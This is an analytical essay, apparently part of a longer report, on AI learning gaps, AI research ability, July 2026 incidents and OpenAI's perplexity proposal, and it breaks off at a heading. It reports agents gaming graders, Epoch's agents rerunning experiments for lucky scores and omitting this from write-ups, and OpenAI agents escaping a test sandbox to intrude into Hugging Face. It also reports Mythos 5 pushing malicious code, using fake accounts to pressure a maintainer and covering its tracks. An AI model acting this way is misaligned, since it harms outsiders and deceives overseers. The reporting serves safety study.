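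Models that make similar first attempts may still know different things. A model may know a lot about signal processing, make a poor first submission anyway, and then draw on that knowledge as soon as it sees a score. Choosing tasks where first attempts are similar also leaves out those where a stronger model starts ahead and keeps those where its strength shows up later and looks like learning.

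Learning speed is also measured per hour, whereas sample efficiency is measured per unit of experience, so an agent can learn faster just by fitting more experience into two hours. Zhu and colleagues checked for this by counting submissions. Newer GPT models submitted more often, but newer models from other companies didn't. A larger share of later models' submissions set a new best score, which is fair evidence that models were getting more out of each graded attempt. The count leaves out the tests agents run for themselves between submissions, which are also experience.

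The trend can't continue for long on this 100-point scale. A model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93, so one that gained 25 points in two hours would have fewer than two doublings left. The data also end with the models of spring 2026. Epoch AI's board-game results from October suggest that models kept getting better at learning within a task, but they use a different measure.

Another experiment shows more directly that the agents were learning. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 on 17 tasks when it worked on each for 12 hours and kept its files and history. When it instead made six separate two-hour attempts at each task, starting from nothing each time, the best attempts averaged 36.1, or 84% of the score with memory. So where a reliable grader can pick the best attempt, several copies without memory are a decent substitute for one that learns.

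This learning depends on the text in the model's context window and on files, and doesn't change the model's weights. Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a million-token context window than with a 200,000-token one, and 4.4 points higher after twelve hours.

### Greenblatt's reply to Patel

Replying to Patel's 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Greenblatt treats the gap as one of degree. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same for AI. Models are worse at this because they are less sample-efficient and bad at checking their own work, especially when they are also trying to score well on the check.

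Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem with checking while building EdgeBench. In an early version of one task, an agent produced a two-legged walker that scored 301.5 on the single course the grader used but averaged about 12 over 100 other trials. On another task, an agent made more than 400 submissions, worked out the hidden answers from the errors the grader reported, and got a perfect 1.000 with a lookup table, while the best submission that modeled the physics scored 0.165. Zhu and colleagues revised or dropped the affected tasks. An agent practicing alone has nobody to correct its tests, so it could learn to score well without learning the task.

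Greenblatt expects developers to get around poor sample efficiency. They can have AI build practice environments and use huge amounts of compute where feedback is scarce. They can also train a model once on far more data than any person sees, then run many copies. Patel, describing the optimists' view on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, accepts that models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training. The optimists answer that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

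Greenblatt also thought in June 2025 that learning was not the main obstacle to most useful work, because agents couldn't match what a software engineer does in three hours. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so slow learning is more likely to be the main obstacle now.

He guessed that AI would fully automate AI research before it learned on the job as efficiently as the best people. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* agrees that learning less efficiently would slow such research without stopping it, because each step can still be shorter than the last even if every step takes 50% longer. But the article also notes that AI researchers would at first rely on a large body of human writing about today's methods. They would have no such writing about a new method they had just discovered, so weak sample efficiency would hurt most there.

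### What the arithmetic proves

Greenblatt backed up his reply with a comparison. He put the computing that a human brain does in a lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon:

10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

So one such run would use as much computing as 3,300 human lifetimes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is at most about 330 lifetimes of computing each.

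Greenblatt uses the ratio to argue that AI must either learn less than a person from each example or need much more computing than a brain to learn as much. If neither were true, a single large training run would contain thousands of lifetimes of learning and should produce a vastly superhuman system, but no run had produced one.

The ratio doesn't prove that compute can make up for the difference. A learner that got 3,300 times less out of each operation than a brain would only match one person, and nobody has measured the real deficit. AI also needs something to learn from, however much compute it has. Text and code provide that for many skills, and AlphaStar shows that a simulator can provide it for a game, but there is no comparable supply for the habits of one company. The estimate of the brain's computing is also uncertain. Sutskever warned that neurons may do more computing than people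 think, and if they do ten times more, the ratios fall to 330 and 33.

The ratio is more worrying than reassuring for safety. If it is roughly right, the hardware for a very fast learner already exists and only the method is missing. Someone could find that method at any time, and tracking the growth of training runs would give no warning.

### Harms where practice is hard to buy

Greenblatt's substitutes work best where an attacker can practice in private and tell success from failure. An attacker looking for flaws in downloadable software, for example, can run its own copy and try thousands of inputs without the maker noticing. Across 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks, UK AISI found that the tasks that take people longer also took more tokens to solve. A bigger token budget therefore lets a model attack harder targets, and a tester who caps the budget will underestimate the model.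 Poor sample efficiency does little to limit this kind of harm.

Other harms allow only a few attempts. If an AI tried to copy its weights out of a developer's network and failed, the developer would probably find out and tighten security. The AI would have to do well on its first attempt, which depends on how well its training carries over to a new setting. That is Sutskever's point about generalization. EdgeBench's measure of learning speed can't show how well training carries over, because Zhu and colleagues chose tasks on which the models' first attempts were about equally good.

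Slow feedback is a separate obstacle. GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions in 12 hours to improve its gravitational-wave analysis. At one attempt a month, that many would take almost 19 years. Feedback comes about that slowly in elections, which are on Patel's list of hard-to-train skills, and in any weapon project that needs long physical experiments. More chips don't make a laboratory culture grow faster, and a simulation helps only if it is accurate.

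A bank's fraud team would probably notice 224 attempts on the same account. But an attacker can spread attempts across thousands of people who never talk to one another, learning from each failure while each person sees only one attempt. Telephone fraud already works this way. An AI's need for many attempts protects people better when banks and police pool their reports, because they can then block a trick elsewhere after it fails once.

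In these harder cases the gap delays the harm, but it is hard to argue that it prevents harm in any of them. Human burglars and coup plotters also get few attempts, and they rely on experience from similar situations. A developer could use records and simulations of other cases to give a model much more of that experience than any person has. The delay is probably longest where the target is unlike anything in those records, such as the inner circle of one particular government.

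## Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method

An AI that could do original AI research might soon close all of the gaps described so far by inventing the missing abilities. Kokotajlo predicts an early date for learning on the job because he expects this to happen. If AI can't do such research, people will have to close the gaps themselves, probably more slowly, and a lack of originality may be the most important gap.

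Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gives two more reasons to watch this ability. Automated research would make it harder for people to understand or control what comes next. Companies would also have a strong incentive to remove people from the process, because the first to automate it could gain a decisive advantage.

### A discovery the models had not read about

Originality is hard to test because a model may have read the answer. Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, takes a human discovery too recent to be in the model's training data and checks whether the model can come up with something equally good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results.

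The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, thousands of dollars' worth of time on specialized chips, and cut them off from the internet. Each had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. The agents didn't have to rediscover SDPO, but they had to think of an idea, program it, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

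Epoch scored each technique by the share of SDPO's improvement over the existing technique that it achieved. This is like CL-Bench's normalized gain, with SDPO's score in place of the maximum. If the existing technique scored 60 and SDPO scored 80, a technique that scored 63 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15%, or 35% on a generous reading. Its technique made training much slower, and the lower figure compares scores after similar amounts of training time. The lower figure also leaves out gains that Epoch ruled out of scope. Sol seems to have got even this far by copying earlier methods. In the full report, which has the same title as the summary, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's share at 2%, which the summary treats as no improvement.

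Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they reran nearly identical training runs, which raises the chance of a good score by luck. If luck alone moves scores with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five identical runs will average about 1.2 points above a typical run. Records of the agents' reasoning show that both recognized the problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both agents also described their mechanisms in detail, though the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

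Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they can't tell how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check every result, which uses up much of the time that automated research is supposed to save.

### Why the newer models' scores are harder to read

New models came out before Epoch finished its write-up, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several experiments went badly, and presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. The two models' scores can't show whether either could have invented the technique.

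Even models that remembered the paper, or were given its text, scored below the original. So part of the difficulty is getting a known idea to work, and a low score from a model that had never seen SDPO isn't purely a sign that it lacked ideas.

The test is also demanding. SDPO worked, whereas most ideas that researchers try don't, and a competent person with 3,000 GPU-hours might well fail to match it too. Fable 5 may also have been handicapped. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities on advanced AI research. If that limit applied in Epoch's test, the 2% partly reflects it.

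Epoch's result is therefore good evidence that the models of summer 2026 couldn't be relied on to invent training methods without supervision on a modest budget, but it is much weaker evidence about why.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues looked more closely at the reasons. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when changes in the data make a model that predicts from tables less accurate. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, GPU credits, and full access to the web.

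The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request to make the prose readable. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The papers' authors nevertheless rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to their own early ones, but had tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them as soon as the results looked weak. The agents tried their most ambitious idea first, so they always ended up with a dull one. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that the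 kind of alarm it had been asked for offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

The agents fell short despite getting useful criticism. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one and pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, although both had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end.

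Unlike the agents in Epoch's test, these agents didn't inflate their results. They began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. One possible reason is that only Epoch's agents had a metric to improve.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge. But the scores were so low that bias probably doesn't explain them. A repeat of the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's scaffolding, produced many of the same weaknesses, except that Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days.

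### The same year in mathematics

In July 2026, Fable 5, the model that scored 2% on Epoch's test, resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question open since 1939 about when maps built from polynomials can be reversed. According to Fortune (2026), the result had been verified by the next morning.

In early December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four. AI systems solved some of the 32, and people relying heavily on AI solved others.

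The most famous of them was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had proved it with Claude. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day.

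Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So people know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but don't yet know why.

djbinder found no support for the idea that AI does well in mathematics by searching for counterexamples, which takes patience more than insight. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

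Mathematicians who know the fields have also seen ideas in the proofs. Roman Sauer, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognized a trick from his own work, used in new ways, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". Human researchers have also borrowed from AI. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. The Decoder reports that within a week human researchers had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture.

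### What a cheap check makes possible

The likeliest explanation for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof cheaply and reliably, while nobody can check a research direction without spending weeks on it. Suppose that one idea in a hundred is good. An agent that tries 300 unrelated ideas has a 95% chance of hitting at least one good one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but it benefits only if it can tell which one it is. If *p* is the share of ideas that are good, and *f* is the chance that a bad idea passes the check, then among the ideas that pass

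share that are good = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

assuming that every good idea passes. With a perfect check, *f* is zero and everything that passes is good. If one bad idea in ten slips through, only about 9% of the ideas that pass are good, and the agent is little better off than before.

OpenAI's release of October 6 shows how much a system can achieve despite a low success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems, so the model failed on roughly nine in ten. In mathematics, such failures use up only computing time. The paper estimates very roughly that each result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If each failure cost about as much, the full cost per result was about eleven times higher, which is still cheap for a problem that people had failed to solve.

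Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Each task has a fixed score that a program can calculate. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. The Decoder reports that Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal index of AI research tasks, which include debugging and improving training recipes.

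Three facts fit the explanation less well. Epoch's task also had a score, and the agents still failed. Kirgis's agents had a critic that correctly rejected their drafts, but they made poor use of it. And only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, so automatic checking can't be the full explanation in mathematics either.

Epoch's case is the easiest to reconcile. Checking a training method required a training run, which used GPU time and gave a noisy result, and the agents exploited the noise. What matters is probably whether a check is reliable and takes little compute, and a score alone guarantees neither. The drafts are harder to explain away. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, since both papers deserved rejection, nobody knows whether the AI reviewer could recognize a good one. But after a long run of rejections, an agent with good judgment would at least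 have tried something else.

Mathematics also differs in who chooses the problem. OpenAI gave its model a list of known problems that people had already judged worth solving. Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in an easier setting and moved to another where he hoped to combine two ideas, and he says Claude supplied a key step near the end. In both cases, people supplied much of the judgment that Kirgis's agents lacked.

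### What is left of the claim

AI can reason about new problems. A system does this when it resolves conjectures that people had worked on for decades, even if it has other limitations.

The evidence still supports the narrower claim that the agents of mid-2026, when they had no easy and reliable check, were bad at deciding which direction to pursue, when to give up on it and when the evidence was good enough. Newer models may have improved. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published the same month, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Those tasks didn't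 test originality, so the results only suggest that the newest models still struggle with some work that lacks a clear score.

### Which harms come with a check

Breaking into a computer resembles proving a theorem because the attack either gives access or doesn't, and an attacker can often test it in private. Nobody needs to understand why the attack works, just as nobody needs to understand 17 million lines of Lean to trust them. Cracking a cipher is also easy to check, since a wrong key produces gibberish. The narrower gap makes little difference to harms like these, even when the attack has to be entirely new.

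Staying hidden afterward is harder, because an intruder who sees no alarm can't tell whether the defenders have missed the intrusion or are quietly watching. Plans to gain political power are harder still, because feedback is so slow. An agent that drops its best idea after one small test, or mistakes a weak result for a strong one, would do badly at both. In both cases the gap probably delays harm. The delay would be shorter if a capable person worked with the AI, choosing the direction as Alpöge did and leaving the checkable steps to the AI.

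Building a more capable AI lies in between. As Patel argued, developers have plenty to measure, but each check takes computing time. That limits a lone agent with 3,000 GPU-hours much more than a large company, whose cluster of 100,000 chips provides that many in under two minutes. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. If it depends mostly on improving scores, the gap they found would do little to stop AI from closing its other gaps.

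AI agents may help safety research less than research on making AI more capable. Researchers can measure fairly easily whether a new method trains a model faster, but detecting a dangerous goal in a model is harder, and an agent that inflates its results would be a poor judge of it. The personality question that Opus 4.8 failed to answer was partly about safety, because personality traits affect whether a model takes actions that nobody approved. If AI first speeds up the work that is easy to score, its abilities could grow faster than people's understanding of how to control them.

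## Harmful autonomous acts in July 2026

Benchmarks suggested that breaking into computers required little of the continual learning and novel reasoning that AI still lacked in mid-2026. Two events that July provided evidence from real targets. OpenAI's models left a test environment and intruded into another company's systems over several days, and an Anthropic model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Nobody had told the models to attack these targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, played a small part in both.

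### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, using 898 tasks that each hide an answer. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how some got out of the test environment. Between July 10 and 12, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. From July 13, they turned to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually took full control of a research cluster.

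*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments shared a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test, and then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it.

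The agents went on attacking Hugging Face for days after most of them had the answer they needed. Some had read how the public version of the test grades answers and concluded that a correct answer alone wouldn't count. OpenAI's internal version didn't have that requirement, so the extra days gained them nothing.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security team got an alert on July 19 and connected it to the intrusion a day later. The known damage was small. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* quotes Hugging Face saying that the intruder reached several credentials and "a limited set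 of internal datasets".

### Mythos 5 and the open-source maintainer

UK AISI ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them live internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people or organizations, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

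In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. It kept at this for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on July 28. It has found no real-world harm, but says several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

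The setup was partly to blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. But in others, the agent attacked outsiders even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

### What happened when Mythos 5 had evidence that the target was real

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it had simply made a mistake, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this at UK AISI by replaying the episode.

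The team went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and had the software compact its history into a summary. They then added statements to the summary, such as one saying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued from there for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating every response so that nothing reached the real internet. The team ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from zero to sixteen added statements. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

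With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and outside the rules, but its behavior didn't change. Even with sixteen statements, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, counting trials in which it only made preparations. A true rate below about 89% would produce 25 out of 25 less than one time in twenty. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

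Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep one. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability does not explain them well. The failure resembles how some models clung to a wrong theory in ARC-AGI-3, except that Mythos 5 could give the right answer when asked.

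The team also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had already failed a hacking challenge several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. Mythos 5.1 did it once in 300 runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The newer Claude models look much safer on these figures, but they also raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested far more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. UK AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better values or are better at spotting a test.

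Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company had already studied four other incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. In July it said the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a readiness to cause harm to finish a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task. In a replica of one of these incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

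Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to its training, since adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. It also admits that its checks before release did not reveal the risk of misbehavior this severe. Anthropic has an interest in finding that its newer models are better, but UK AISI, which could read the model's full reasoning, reached much the same diagnosis of Mythos 5.

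### Which abilities the acts needed

The same month, Epoch AI found that practice barely helped models at Earthborne Rangers. The evidence on learning comes from similar models of the same period, because the article did not cover GPT-5.6 or Mythos 5, the models that did the harm.

The four abilities that seemed most likely to matter for dangerous autonomy all came up in July, but the models didn't show all of them:

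| Ability | OpenAI's models | Mythos 5 in its worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Acting for days without losing the thread | Yes, as a group | For 34 hours |
| Gaining access or resources | Yes, at two companies | Accounts only; the code never got in |
| Recovering from setbacks | Rebuilt their message board after OpenAI wiped it | Covered its tracks and considered using a new identity |
| Adapting to people who respond | Little evidence | Tried and failed |

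Shared notes partly substituted for memory. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication often began when one agent left a note as external memory and another agent came across it. Agents could then build on one another's discoveries and continue one another's work. On July 5, while dealing with an outage, OpenAI's security team began a clean-up that wiped the agents' shared board. The leaders of that response didn't know the board existed. By July 8 the agents had a new one. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in UK AISI's test, where an agent left public offers to cooperate and later agents reused accounts it had created.

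Having many agents also helped. Some looked for weaknesses, others looked for credentials, and others handled coordination, so a discovery by one was soon available to all. But agents also got in the way of one another's work, and one that had balked at unauthorized action went ahead after another agent posted permission it had no authority to give.

The models had also been learning slowly, through changes to their weights. OpenAI reports that training reinforced elaborate cheating, which became more common during a run that fed into the internal model behind most of the intrusion. OpenAI says this may have contributed to what happened in July.

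Novelty mattered less. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agents had not invented a wholly new method of hacking. He was struck by how they combined several weaknesses and kept going. OpenAI says some of those weaknesses were previously unknown, so the agents did find new ones, but these were of a familiar kind, and the agents could tell immediately when an attempt worked.

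Some of the models' limitations may have made matters worse. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An agent that can't tell when a task is hopeless is less useful, but it is also more likely to try something reckless after many failed attempts.

In other cases, a lack of ability did protect people. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back in the 100 scenarios, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than the harm or the rules. Järviniemi and colleagues think this partly explains why the attack rate rose across OpenAI's successive models, from 0% to 7% to 32%. But the missing ability isn't obviously the one that ARC-AGI-3 measures. Opus 5 scored about four times as high as GPT-5.6 on that test but attacked a seventh as often, mainly because it reasoned that attacking was wrong or out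 of scope.

### How far the July events support the inference

Models with these gaps did harm anyway, but the Hugging Face intrusion is weaker evidence than it seems that the gaps make no difference. Its main driver was an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has published that model's scores on tests of learning or novel reasoning, and it may have been much better at both. GPT-5.6 played a smaller part, reproducing one of the attacks and copying some private test data to a public page. That fits Epoch's finding that models follow good advice better than they produce it, though OpenAI's account doesn't make clear how much GPT-5.6 took from the other agents.

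Mythos 5 is a better example of a single model acting alone, but its attack failed. The events show that mid-2026 models would attempt serious harm without being asked, and that a large group of them could make substantial progress toward it. They don't show that one model with a known gap could do the same alone.

Both organizations had also reduced the models' safeguards, so such harm is much less likely in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such tests when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach. OpenAI got both results after the event, when it knew what to look for. Anthropic, however, found that one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed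 the company's worst incident because Mythos 5 argued persuasively that everything was simulated.

The missing safeguards, however, matter little to whether these gaps block dangerous autonomy, because adding or removing a filter that blocks attacks doesn't change how well a model learns. If models without safeguards could break in despite their gaps, then it was the safeguards, not the gaps, that had been protecting people from break-ins.

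People contained both events. UK AISI did so within an hour of its alert, and OpenAI began stopping the runs on the day of its alert. Noticing the events was harder than containing them. A team at OpenAI had seen an agent use the message board in late May, but the people handling the July outage didn't learn why this mattered.

Neither event was a long campaign against someone who was trying to stop it. The closest was Mythos 5's exchange with the maintainer, which the maintainer won. Mythos 5 responded to the maintainer's doubts with more fake supporters, a poor way to win over someone who is already suspicious. A patient attacker might spend a year making useful contributions and learning what the maintainer cares about, and submit the malicious code only after earning some trust. An agent that stops improving after a dozen attempts would probably be bad at this.

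One refusal is weak evidence, though, because Mythos 5 could have approached hundreds of maintainers at once. As of late 2026, the gap in continual learning probably delays campaigns that depend on spending months winning over a particular person, but makes little difference to an intrusion that takes a few days.

### What developers' thresholds measure

OpenAI and Anthropic publish frameworks that set out which AI abilities would call for stronger safeguards. In their 2025 versions, neither company made learning after release a condition for its thresholds on AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its first self-improvement threshold at a model that helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, and its highest at fully automated AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level,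 remote researcher. OpenAI did mention novelty in its section on cyberattacks, where a model could reach the highest level by carrying out new attack strategies against well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

These thresholds may still implicitly require learning on the job. If Patel is right that people are valuable at work mainly because they learn this way, a model can't fully automate a researcher's work until it can too. The threshold would then give late warning of harms that don't require automating all of a researcher's work. For example, in its risk assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model "well below" the company's human engineers at automated AI research, and METR's tests supported that judgment. In the same document, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks.

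In August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities", and it now requires monitoring of their reasoning whenever they use tools. In UK AISI's scenarios, Astra attacked more often than any model except Mythos 5. But in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it could attack real targets at a quite different rate.

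Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, acts against its developer. It lists opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action among the relevant capabilities. These capabilities are closer to what Mythos 5 attempted in July, when it edited its earlier activity to look innocent, than continual learning or novel reasoning are. Mythos 5 wasn't very good at keeping secrets. The maintainer rejected its code, and its internet traffic triggered the alert that ended the test.

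## OpenAI's proposal to track AI by a single number

OpenAI's own framework sets separate thresholds for cyberattacks and for AI research. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a simpler system for the whole industry. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and no company would pass a limit until it had shown adequate safeguards. The limits would move over time. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

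Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, tracking that process is a good way to track AI as a whole. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), companies would stay below a first limit until their monitoring of AI behavior reached a concrete milestone. Neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks.

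Pachocki's limits would be based on perplexity "and other measurements", but perplexity is the only measure OpenAI has worked out in any detail. A limit on perplexity would measure risk by a single number.

### What perplexity measures

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is its average surprise at the tokens that actually came next, and its perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

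loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = *e*^loss

*p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ to the second, and so on for all *n* tokens. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. These multiply to 0.01, so the loss is −ln(0.01) / 4, or about 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among about three equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

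OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. The table gives the loss levels Pachocki reported, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The perplexities follow from the formula.

| Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
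| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", which Pachocki expects |

Going from GPT-3.5 to solving famous open problems corresponds to a fall from 2.7 equally likely options to only 2.1. When OpenAI published the chart, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A loss limit of 0.70 is therefore measurable, but people have to guess what a model at that limit could do.

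Loss reflects how well a model learns within a file. A model that picks up the file's naming conventions from its first lines will predict the rest better. But loss doesn't measure whether the model remembers those conventions in the next file. It also doesn't capture the benefit of reasoning at length before answering, because, as Pachocki notes, that doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

### METR's reading of the data

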